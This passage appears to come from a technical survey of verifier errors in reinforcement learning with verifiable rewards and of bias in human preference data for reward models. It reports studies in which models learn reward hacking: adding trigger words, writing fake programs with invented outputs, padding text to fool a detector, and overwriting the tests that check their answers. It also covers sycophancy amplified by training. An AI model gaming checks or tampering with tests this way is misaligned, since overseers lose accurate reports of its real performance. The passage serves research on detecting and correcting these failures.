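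These weights also avoid dividing by J, so they don't become huge when the verifier is poor. This fits the experiments by Cai and colleagues, in which the forward correction learned faster than the backward one and stayed stable under heavier noise. But the weights equal the observed reward minus a constant. In a basic policy gradient, subtracting a constant changes the variance of the updates but not their average direction, so this correction can't reverse a preference either. Gupta and Joshi explain that in GRPO, both corrections have to come after the group normalisation, which would otherwise cancel them.

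Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training. A rule-based checker may reject 12/36 when the answer key lists 1/3, so they have a small language model recheck about 10% of its rejections. If the checker passes 400 responses and rejects 600, the language model rechecks 60 of the rejections. If it finds 12 of them correct, that suggests about 120 of the 600 were correct. Assuming every response that passed was also correct, there were 520 correct responses, and the false-negative rate is 120/520, or about 23%.

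This method has an important advantage over using spoiled answers: its sample comes from the policy's own responses and changes as the policy does. It assumes that every answer that passes is correct, which is often reasonable for rule-based checkers. The checker that Cai and colleagues tested on the MATH-500 benchmark rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

However, the second model has to be accurate. On the same benchmark, a language model used as a verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A second model with these error rates would accept about 26 of the 60 responses in the example instead of 12, which would raise the estimated false-negative rate from 23% to 40%.

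When Cai and colleagues made the checker reject answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gain over a plain rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points. TinyV, another method in Gupta and Joshi's survey, sends every rejected response to a small model and rewards those the model accepts. It adds 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthens each training step by 6%. Unlike a correction based on average rates, TinyV can change which responses earn a reward.

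### Wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes

All these corrections assume random errors, but if the answer key is wrong for a question, the verifier makes the same mistake every time it marks that question. Suppose that on every question the model gives the correct answer 40% of the time, one popular wrong answer 30% of the time, and other wrong answers the remaining 30%. Suppose also that for half the questions, the key lists the popular wrong answer instead of the correct one.

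Over all questions, the verifier's false negative rate is 0.5 and its false positive rate is 0.25, so J, which is one minus their sum, is 0.25. On the questions with a wrong key, the verifier rewards the popular mistake and rejects the correct answer. The backward correction multiplies both advantages by four, so it pushes the model towards the mistake four times as hard. The forward correction gives every pass a weight of 0.5 and every fail a weight of −0.5, so it also rewards the mistake. Knowing the exact rates doesn't help, because they are averages over questions with a correct key and questions with a wrong one.

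Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the data behind earlier reports that language models learn almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys as from correct ones. The wrong keys were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had been marked as wrong. Zhu and Kang checked them with GPT-5 Pro, with a second model as a judge, and by hand, and removed 16.4% because they were correct or might have been.

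This left 12,769 problems with wrong keys. A model trained on them scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys, and did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the required format. When allowed several attempts at each problem, the model trained on wrong keys solved fewer problems than it had before training.

Training on the wrong keys also gave the model a 149% higher average reward than training on correct ones, since it was already inclined to give those answers. Its choices also became less varied, which left it fewer chances to discover better answers. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. A developer who tracked only the observed reward would conclude that the wrong keys were working better.

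Zhu and Kang then made half of the keys wrong and tried five variants of GRPO, including the forward correction with the true error rates. As the example above predicts, none was consistently better than ordinary GRPO, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct keys.

The same thing happened with human mistakes. BIRD is a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries. Zhu and Kang checked a sample of 600 examples by hand and corrected the 372 that had errors. Models trained on the corrected sample were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate than models trained on the original. The forward correction didn't consistently help, and it made one large model significantly worse. With this kind of error, replacing wrong labels with trusted ones helped more than using the trusted ones to estimate an error rate.

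### When models tolerate wrong labels

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found more tolerance of wrong answer keys in a similar experiment, where they replaced some of the keys with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the keys wrong. Llama models on the same subjects, and Qwen models on graph problems, did worse once half the keys were wrong.

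The two studies conflict less than it seems, because Rahman and colleagues mostly ask whether a model still improves on its starting point, whereas Zhu and Kang compare it with a model trained on correct keys. Zhu and Kang's model gained as much from a reward for format alone, so improvement over the starting point is weak evidence that a Qwen model learned from the content of the labels.

Llama's training reward on mathematics hardly changed as Rahman and colleagues made more of the answer keys wrong, which suggests that the model fitted wrong answers almost as easily as correct ones. They link this to *reasoning faithfulness*, the share of responses whose steps support the final answer. Llama often reached correct answers through steps that didn't justify them. Rahman and colleagues then trained a Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and on worked solutions with explicit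 reasoning. After this training, reinforcement learning improved the model even when 70% of the keys were still wrong.

Their results also make it unclear whether a calibration set is the best use of trusted labels. Trained on only eight correctly labelled mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 before its training reward levelled off. A model trained on 2,048 questions was doing no better at that point. Llama needed at least 512 questions to generalise well.

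El Mansouri and colleagues had trusted answers to about 1,494 questions, more than either model needed, but used them only to estimate two error rates, not for training. Their models were different and smaller, so the same numbers may not apply. Still, the natural comparison is a model trained only on those 1,494 questions with an exact answer check. If that model did as well as theirs, the noisy rewards on the other 80% of the data would have added nothing. Gold Loss Correction makes fuller use of its trusted examples, both to estimate the confusion matrix and to train the final classifier.

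## Verifier errors that the trained model learns to trigger

A wrong answer key rewards mistakes that the model already makes. A verifier can also have a flaw that the model rarely triggers at first but learns to trigger all the time because doing so earns reward. Egashira and colleagues deliberately built such flaws into a verifier to compare them with random errors and measure the true reward throughout training.

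### The arithmetic experiment

The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 481.869 + 519.413 + 776.7711 − 734.133. The main models were Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 new questions, with four responses per question. The researchers set the difficulty so that both models began with a reward of about 0.2 and reached about 0.9 with an error-free verifier. After training, each model answered 500 new questions 16 times. The table gives the share of these answers that were correct.

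| Verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails correct answers that contain a certain formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Fails correct answers that lack this mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
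| Passes any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points and OLMo's by up to 13.5. A model can often learn to avoid a systematic false negative. When the verifier gave no reward for English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo padded its responses with repeated English words until the language detector misclassified them. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual.

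When the trigger word was "Certainly", Qwen put it at the start and then calculated mostly correctly. With "python", it wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. In one example the program was set up correctly, but the stated result was −33.054 instead of 79.637.

The "Certainly" model could still do the task. It got at least one of its 16 attempts right on 90.0% of questions, compared with 91.0% for the model trained without errors. The "python" model did so on 4.0%, down from 86.2% before training.

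A verifier with fewer errors can also produce a worse model. Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerance of the verifier that accepted answers close to the right one, so that it accepted errors in only one direction. It now accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but both models ended up worse, probably because a one-sided tolerance teaches the model to overestimate or underestimate.

For another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, even a tolerance of one part in ten thousand caused a plateau, and every larger tolerance tested caused a collapse. The real verifier that Xin found accepting off-by-one answers also has a tolerance of one part in ten thousand. The "python" flaw did not harm Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct because the model never wrote that word during training.

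### Which triggers do harm

To predict the damage, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage* as the average advantage, calculated with true rewards, of the responses that contain the trigger. It is positive if those responses are better than average. They tested 51 three-word phrases, each of which appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's responses before training. The table shows four of them, with the product of the two measures added.

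| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Product | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.011 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.033 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 0.02 |

Gupta and Joshi write that the loss of accuracy follows the conditional advantage times the initial frequency. These four examples don't fit that summary, since the two negative products belong to the best and the worst outcome. Egashira and colleagues don't multiply the two measures. They describe four cases:

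- A common trigger with a negative advantage causes collapse. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.
- A common trigger with a positive advantage causes a plateau, because the behaviour it rewards is partly useful.
- A rare trigger with a positive advantage spreads along with correct answers, and also causes a plateau.
- A rare trigger with a negative advantage dies out, because learning the task makes it rarer still.

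The trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" earned a false pass only half the time, the models didn't exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than normal. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low, but that measure is calculated only from true rewards, so it doesn't depend on how often the verifier errs.

A simpler explanation is that the model learns whichever behaviour has the higher average reward. If code-like responses are nearly always wrong, their average reward is about the probability that the verifier wrongly accepts them. The average reward for careful calculation is the model's accuracy, which can reach 0.86 for Qwen. When the error probability is 1, no behaviour has a higher average reward than writing code-like responses. At 0.5, calculation has the higher reward once the model gets more than half of its answers right. At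 0.8, the two rewards are close, and Qwen's accuracy first fell, then began to recover after about 100 steps, though not to its normal level.

### Random errors and the sign of J

For random errors, Rad and colleagues found a much simpler rule. Let w be the probability that the model answers a question wrongly. In their idealised version of GRPO with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, w changes at the rate

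−η × (J/σ) × w² × (1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer, and a smaller J slows this down. At zero the model drifts without improving, and below zero it learns to be wrong.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python programming problems for 1,410 steps, with five runs per setting. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. It reached 20.8% with a perfect verifier and 18.6% with one whose J was 0.7. It ended at 13.4% when J was zero and fell to 0.16% when J was −0.1.

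The σ in the equation explains why false positives do more harm than false negatives at the same J better than Rad and colleagues' formulas for late training do. Take a question that the model gets right 13% of the time, and a J of 0.3. σ is about 0.19 if all errors are false negatives, because few responses pass, and about 0.44 if all are false positives, because most pass. Early learning is therefore more than twice as fast with false negatives. Rad and colleagues say that the greater harm from false positives supports their formulas, but the formulas imply the opposite, since errors shrink in proportion to 1/t² when there are no false negatives and only to 1/t when there are some.

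Rad and colleagues summarise their theory as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise lowers the final accuracy, but the two results are compatible because their proof assumes a fixed penalty for drifting from the starting model. With that penalty, training settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance, and a smaller J weakens the effect of the reward. Rad and colleagues derive the same result when they add a penalty to their equation.

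A limited training budget also lowers accuracy. The runs by Rad and colleagues had no penalty, yet the model trained at a J of 0.7 was 2.2 points behind when training stopped. Rad and colleagues leave open whether it would have caught up with more training.

J doesn't fully predict how training will turn out, even when the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although J was 0.4. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of rewards reversed, compared with 75.9% without noise.

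The rule fails for errors that a model can trigger. In the "python" experiment, the verifier passed every correct answer, so its false-negative rate was zero and J could never be negative. Accuracy still fell from 20.6% to 0.6%. The rule assumes that every wrong response is equally likely to pass, but here some wrong responses always passed, and training made them more common.

### How observed reward can rise while accuracy falls

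*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this process for a verifier that never rejects a correct answer. Suppose the verifier passes 60% of responses and a sixth of those are wrong, so 50% of all responses are correct. If training raises the pass rate to 90% but half of the passed responses are wrong, only 45% of all responses are correct. The observed reward has risen by 30 percentage points while accuracy has fallen by 5.

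They also derive when the share of wrong answers among the passes, q, grows. Let h, g and n be the gradients of the log-probability of wrongly accepted, correct and rejected responses. For idealised training in very small steps, q grows exactly when

(h − g)·(g − n) + q × |h − g|² > 0.

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct responses to rejected ones also makes wrongly accepted responses more likely relative to correct ones. It can also be negative, which protects the model. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so exploitation can reinforce itself.

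A developer can't tell from the training record alone whether the model has learned to trigger verifier errors, even if the record includes every response, verdict and gradient. As in the mirror argument for corrupt rewards, the records are the same whether all accepted responses are correct or some are wrong, so any test based on them is equally likely to flag a problem in both cases. Moya and colleagues also prove that no adjustment based only on this record can be guaranteed to make accepted errors rarer without making correct responses rarer too.

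These proofs assume that any accepted response might be right or wrong. A person who reads the responses and can do arithmetic has more information, and would soon notice the invented program outputs.

### Why an inverse goes out of date

Suppose a verifier's only mistake is to pass wrong answers that contain the trigger word, and engineers measure its error rates before training, when 5% of wrong answers contain it. The corrected reward is then 1 for a pass and about −0.05 for a fail. Once nearly every wrong answer contains the word, the false-positive rate is close to 1 and J is close to zero, so the verifier's output carries almost no information about correctness for a correction to recover. But the old correction still gives every pass the reward for a correct answer.

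In the main experiments by Egashira and colleagues, exploitable errors pushed the false-positive rate close to 1 by about step 50, although the verifier never changed. El Mansouri and colleagues do not update their error rates during training and leave this to future work.

There is less evidence of drift with natural verifiers, and most of it comes secondhand from Gupta and Joshi's survey. *Variation in Verification* reports that a verifier without an answer key rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. It compared different models rather than stages of one training run.

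Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with a judge that checked responses against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the response didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, there was no such trend. Rewards that a model generates for itself can also drift.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes similar behaviour in a reward model that scores an agent's individual steps. The score kept rising during training, while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. Training several reward models on different parts of the data didn't reveal the problem, because all their scores kept rising.

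Drift isn't inevitable, though. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, another study in the survey, used programming tests that let some wrong programs through. These false passes inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly affected accuracy on new problems, and they didn't become more common over 800 steps.

### How much trusted feedback is enough

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the flawed verifier with an error-free one at regular intervals. In the case where training had plateaued, using the error-free verifier once every 10 steps was enough to reduce the plateau to a delay. With the "python" trigger, using it that often only slightly slowed the collapse, and preventing the collapse required using it every 2 steps.

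In most cases the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct calculation. The flawed verifier then passed every response. When all responses to a question get the same reward, their advantages are zero, so from then on the models learned only from the error-free steps.

With 256 responses per step, using trusted feedback on one step in ten requires 12,800 trusted verdicts over 500 steps, and using it on one in two requires 64,000. Both are far more than the about 1,500 that El Mansouri and colleagues used for calibration. Training a model only on the error-free steps would show whether the flawed verifier contributed anything.

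Trusted labels may be more useful if developers use them to check responses that the verifier has already accepted. Moya and colleagues use these audits, which reveal whether an accepted response is correct, to calculate a correction to each update. They prove that the correction lowers the probability of incorrect responses that the verifier accepts and raises that of correct responses, provided it outweighs the effect of the verifier's reward. When they trained a language model with a flawed verifier, the model's reward rose while its accuracy fell. The correction reversed the fall in accuracy, even though only some responses had been audited.

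### Evidence from 58 studies

Gupta and Joshi's survey is the broadest check on whether the arithmetic results hold elsewhere. Gupta and Joshi searched Google Scholar, OpenReview and a preprint server for work published up to September 2026, and followed the references of four key papers. They read the promising papers in full and kept 58. For each one, they recorded the verifier, the kind of errors it made, the training set-up, the effect on training, and any remedy and what it required.

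Their main conclusion is that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger make training plateau or collapse, while random errors mostly slow learning. Systematic errors that the policy can't trigger, such as wrong answer keys, reduce accuracy gradually or do little harm.

Models have learned to trigger errors in several natural verifiers. Helff and colleagues trained models on puzzles that ask for a general rule, with a verifier that checked only whether the response labelled the given examples correctly. The models learned to list the labels without finding a rule, and the observed and true rewards began to diverge at about step 250. Some judge models accept responses that contain certain short strings but no answer. When Li and colleagues trained models against such a judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

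Models also differ in whether they find an exploit. When Khalifa and colleagues let eight models overwrite the program that tested their answers, only two learned to do so. They then trained six models on examples, 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating. Two of the six, both from the Qwen family, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

The survey's evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Most tasks are mathematical, few of the trained models have more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results rest on a single training run. Because the studies differ so much, Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction of effects, not their size. They took the distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues, and they apply it to other studies more than they test it against alternatives. Only seven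 studies tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models.

### The dispute over random rewards

The heavy use of Qwen models matters because Qwen can improve even when its rewards are unrelated to its answers, a result Gupta and Joshi discuss at length. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. J is zero for random rewards, so the model shouldn't have improved. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gain largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

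The improvement has three competing explanations. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping amplifies habits the model already has, in this case reasoning in the style of computer code. *Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the model hadn't seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs. Exploitation* finds the effect of clipping too small to explain the improvement, reports gains in other model families too, and attributes the gains to the strength of the model.

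Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Memorisation probably explains much of the difference between old and new benchmarks, but it doesn't explain gains on problems the model hasn't seen.

The arithmetic experiment shows how a model's accuracy can rise a lot without the model learning anything new. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base answered 20.6% of the questions correctly at the standard sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the responses are, and 53.3% at a lower temperature. Any training that makes a model favour its most likely responses could produce a similar gain, whether or not the rewards are correct.

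## Biased human comparisons and the reward models trained on them

When people compare responses to train a reward model, their choices reflect both what they value and the mistakes they make. Whether a reward model can separate the two depends on how the mistakes vary between comparisons and between raters.

### From choices to rewards

Most reward models rest on the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

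P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

This model of raters predicts that they choose each option 50% of the time when the rewards are equal, and the higher-reward option 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 88% when it is 2. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it until the choices in the data are as probable as possible. With enough data, they can also infer reward differences from how often raters choose each option, so a 73% preference implies a difference of 1. If raters follow this model, the comparisons determine every reward up to an added constant, which is harmless.

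Now suppose every rater unintentionally adds 0.2 to a response's reward for each 100 words. The table compares these raters with others who truly value length.

| | Response A, 200 words | Response B, 500 words | Raters who choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased raters: true reward | 1.0 | 0.7 | 57% if unbiased |
| Biased raters: reward plus length bias | 1.4 | 1.7 | 43% |
| Raters who value length: true reward | 1.4 | 1.7 | 43% |

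The two groups make the same choices on this pair and on every other, so a reward model fitted to either group learns the same rewards. *BA-DPO* (2026) proves that, in general, a reward function can absorb whatever part of a bias all raters share, but not the differences between raters. Comparing raters' judgments, as Dawid and Skene did, doesn't reveal the shared part either.

Training a policy on these rewards favors padded responses. Adding 1,000 words of padding that lowers the true reward by 1 still raises the learned reward by 1.

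Length bias of this kind is common in real data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites studies in which longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones and training amplifies a slight preference for length. But some questions need long answers. Two methods that weakened the link between reward and length also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer response.

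Raters may also share a tendency to agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses comparisons between a response that endorses the user's stated view and one that corrects it. A rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to prefer the endorsement, and the average preference across such comparisons determines whether training makes the model more or less agreeable.

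Even a small bias of this sort can matter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives the example of a shift from 50% to 53%, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.12, or 60 extra words in the length example. About a thousand comparisons would reveal the shift, but not whether it is a mistake or a preference.

Developers need some outside knowledge to tell these apart. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses mathematics questions, whose answers can be made longer or shorter while staying correct. A reward model that prefers a verbose wrong answer to a brief correct one is clearly mistaken. This test changes the response, which is much easier to do without harming anyone than changing what a user experiences, as Biechy and colleagues did.

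### Treating mistakes as rare exceptions

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume that most comparisons are sound and a few are badly wrong. They give each comparison its own error term δ, so that the probability of the rater's choice becomes σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δ). Their algorithm fits the reward model and the error terms together by minimising the average over all comparisons of

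−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δ) + λ|δ|.

The first part is the usual measure of misfit. The second is a penalty that keeps most error terms at exactly zero, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets its strength.

For a fixed reward model, the best δ is zero when the model gives the rater's choice a probability of at least 1 − λ. Otherwise, the best δ raises that probability to exactly 1 − λ. This limits the influence of surprising choices. In ordinary fitting, a choice's influence on the reward model is one minus its probability, so a choice with a probability of 1% has an influence of 0.99. With λ = 0.7, the influence never exceeds 0.7.

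Bukharin and colleagues prove a guarantee for a finite set of situations and responses with bounded rewards and errors. If s of n comparisons are corrupt, the squared error in the rewards is at most a constant times

(4s + C × number of situation-response pairs) / n,

where C is another constant. The error vanishes with more data if s grows more slowly than n, for example if 100 of 10,000 comparisons are wrong but only 1,000 of a million. If a steady 1% are wrong, the bound levels off instead.

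The theorem shows that a few wrong comparisons do little harm in a large dataset, but it doesn't show that the error terms help. It sets the penalty at a level that corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula above. At that level, increasing an error term always raises the penalty by more than it lowers the loss, so every error term is zero and the method reduces to ordinary fitting with bounded rewards.

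The evidence for the error terms is therefore experimental. Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots on comparisons with three kinds of artificial mistakes. In the harshest kind, the simulated rater got the clearest comparisons wrong. The table gives the average return over ten runs as a share of the return from training on the true reward. Each cell lists the result for standard fitting first, then for fitting with error terms.

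| Comparisons reversed | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.19 / 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.15 / 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

The error terms helped in 26 of the 27 settings tested, although the spread between runs was often larger than the gain. Both methods lost most of the achievable return when a quarter of the comparisons were reversed.

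They also trained Llama-2 7B on human comparisons of dialogue responses and summaries, using *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Adding the error terms raised the win rate against the starting model from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. Filtering out suspicious comparisons did slightly better on summaries but required twice as much training. With 800 test prompts per task, each win rate has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. Claude 3 Sonnet judged the outputs, so a bias it shared with the human raters would not have lowered the win rates.

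### Why a consistent bias escapes

The length bias affects nearly every comparison. Suppose two responses differ by 300 words. To attribute the bias to rater error, the method would need an error term of 0.6 for this pair and similar terms for nearly every other pair, each with its own penalty. A reward model that adds 0.2 per 100 words fits the same choices with no error terms, so its total loss is lower.

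The method can even work against careful raters. Suppose nine raters in ten have the length bias and one does not. If two responses are equal except that one is 1,500 words longer, the biased reward model gives the longer one a 95% chance of being chosen. When the careful rater picks the shorter one, that choice looks like a mistake, and the cap reduces its influence.

One of the robot experiments did involve a consistent bias, a short-sighted rater who gave more weight to the last steps of each clip. In the most short-sighted case, the error terms raised HalfCheetah's score from 0.69 to 0.79. This bias depends on a step's position in the clip, which isn't an input to the reward model, so the model can't learn the bias completely. That may be why the error terms still helped.

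Other methods built for random mistakes have similar trouble. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated raters whose errors depended on features of the behaviour they compared. A leading noise-robust method became much worse in some settings, and a method with no protection against noise outperformed it in most. They also found that language models used as raters make errors with similar characteristics.

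### Limiting the amount of corruption

Another approach limits the number of mistakes but assumes nothing about their kind. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) assumes an adversary who can inspect a dataset of comparisons and change up to a fraction ε of it in any way, including the behaviour that the raters compared.

Their method fits the reward to the fraction 1 − ε of the data that the reward explains best. It alternates between keeping the comparisons most probable under the current reward and refitting the reward to them. To allow for the remaining uncertainty, two of their three algorithms choose a policy that does well under the least favourable reward that still fits the data.

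The guarantees depend on how well the comparisons cover the possible behaviours. With thorough coverage, the bound on the loss compared with the best policy is roughly proportional to ε, so reducing the corruption from 4% to 1% cuts the bound to a quarter. Under weaker coverage conditions, the bound grows with √ε or the fourth root of ε, so the same reduction cuts it only to a half or about 70% of its original value, respectively. In every case, the bound stays above zero however much data there is.

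A length bias fits this description if ε is large enough. In the example above, the bias changes about 15% of raters' verdicts on the pair. But the guarantee then allows a correspondingly large loss. Trimming doesn't remove the bias either, because a biased reward fits the biased comparisons well. The developers must also know ε, which they can't learn from the comparisons.

If raters improve with practice, a better guarantee might be possible. In *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2025) study a learner that shows a person two options in each round and sees which one they choose. In round t, the person can misjudge the difference between the options by any amount up to a constant times t^(ρ − 1), where ρ lies between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.5, for example, the limit after 10,000 rounds is a hundredth of its initial value. Over T rounds, the errors can add up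 to about T^ρ.

In the worst case, any learner's total regret provably grows at least as fast as the larger of √T and T^ρ, even if the learner knows ρ. For ρ = 0.75 and T = 10,000, √T is 100 and T^ρ is 1,000, so the term due to errors sets the bound.

The proof uses two possible people whose preferences on one feature have opposite signs, with weights β and −β. The error cancels this feature's effect on the feedback, so the learner gets the same feedback from both people. Cheng and colleagues set β² proportional to T^(ρ − 1), which makes β small enough for the error to stay within its limit. Because the learner doesn't know the sign, it loses about β² per round, or about T^ρ over T rounds. They first prove this for numerical feedback and then extend it to comparisons.

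The paper also gives an algorithm that matches this limit up to logarithmic factors by learning more slowly when ρ is high. If ρ is below 1, the average regret per round still falls to zero. If ρ = 1, the bias never fades, as with the shared length bias, and the average regret might not fall at all.

### Using differences between raters

If one rater adds 0.3 to a response's score per 100 words and another adds 0.1, training a separate reward model for each rater will show the difference of 0.2 but not how much of each number is bias. The true value of length could be 0.1, in which case only the first rater is biased, or it could be zero, in which case both are.

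Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that a learner can resolve this ambiguity if the raters are diverse in the right way. Their theorem treats each response as a set of hidden features and each rater's reward as a weighted sum of some of them, plus noise. It then needs three main conditions:

- Every rater cares about all the features that should count.
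- No feature that shouldn't count influences every rater.
- The responses and the raters' weights vary enough to tell the features apart.

Suppose one rater responds to accuracy, clarity and length, a second to accuracy, clarity and flattery, and a third to accuracy, clarity and formatting. Only accuracy and clarity influence all three, so a reward model that uses only these features is not influenced by length, flattery or formatting. If all three raters liked length, the method would count length as legitimate. In the example with 0.3 and 0.1, it would also count length as legitimate unless a third rater ignored length completely.

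The first two conditions conflict, because adding raters makes it more likely that someone is free of a given bias but also more likely that someone ignores a feature that should count. One rater who doesn't care about clarity is enough to remove clarity from the shared set. A universal bias stays in the shared set no matter how many raters there are.

Ng and colleagues also prove a result for developers who know which feature causes the bias and can measure it, as they can with length. The learner then keeps only the hidden features that are statistically independent of the measured one. This can discard features the developers want, such as thoroughness if thorough answers tend to be longer.

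The experiments on text cover only this second case. In one, the phrase "Yes, you are right" often came before correct answers in the training data, but this link was weaker in the test data. In the other, positive shoe reviews in the training data mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The table gives the lowest accuracy across the test sets.

| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Shoe reviews |
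|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Earlier method that penalises dependence on the bias | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Ng and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The new method did best but was not far above chance. A further test on the shoe reviews suggests that most of the gain didn't come from removing the bias. A reward model trained on all the hidden features, including the biased ones, reached 0.55, compared with 0.31 for the standard model. Keeping only the unbiased features added five points. Removing the biased features had a clearer effect on a direct measure of bias, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15.

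### Adding absolute judgements

Raters may also disagree because a response appeals to some people more than to others. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, describe each response by a mean reward r and a spread s. The probability that raters prefer A to B is then

Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

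Comparisons alone do not determine the means and spreads. Suppose the means are 2 and 1 and the spreads are 0.6 and 0.8. The difference in means and the denominator are both 1, so 84% of raters prefer A. If all four numbers double, the difference and the denominator both become 2, and the preference is still 84%. It also stays at 84% if the same constant is added to both means.

Fang and colleagues add two absolute judgements for each response, called *anchors*: whether it reaches a low threshold τ₁ and whether it reaches a higher threshold τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the bell curve that correspond to the probabilities of a yes. Each anchor then gives one equation, r − τ₁ = s × z₁ and r − τ₂ = s × z₂. Subtracting the second from the first gives

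s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁.

For example, suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and a response has an 84% probability of reaching the first and a 16% probability of reaching the second. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so the spread and the mean are both 1. A single yes or no per threshold isn't enough to determine these probabilities for one response, so the model has to learn them from similar responses.

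Existing datasets rarely contain such judgements, so Fang and colleagues produced them with an existing reward model or a language model judge. They trained reward models on four datasets in which raters often disagreed. The table shows the accuracy of the Llama-3.2-3B reward models for two of these datasets. RewardBench and PPE-P are tests of reward models. The anchors in the last row come from DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

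| Reward model | MultiPref: RewardBench | MultiPref: PPE-P | HelpSteer3: RewardBench | HelpSteer3: PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Mean and spread, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and spread, two anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

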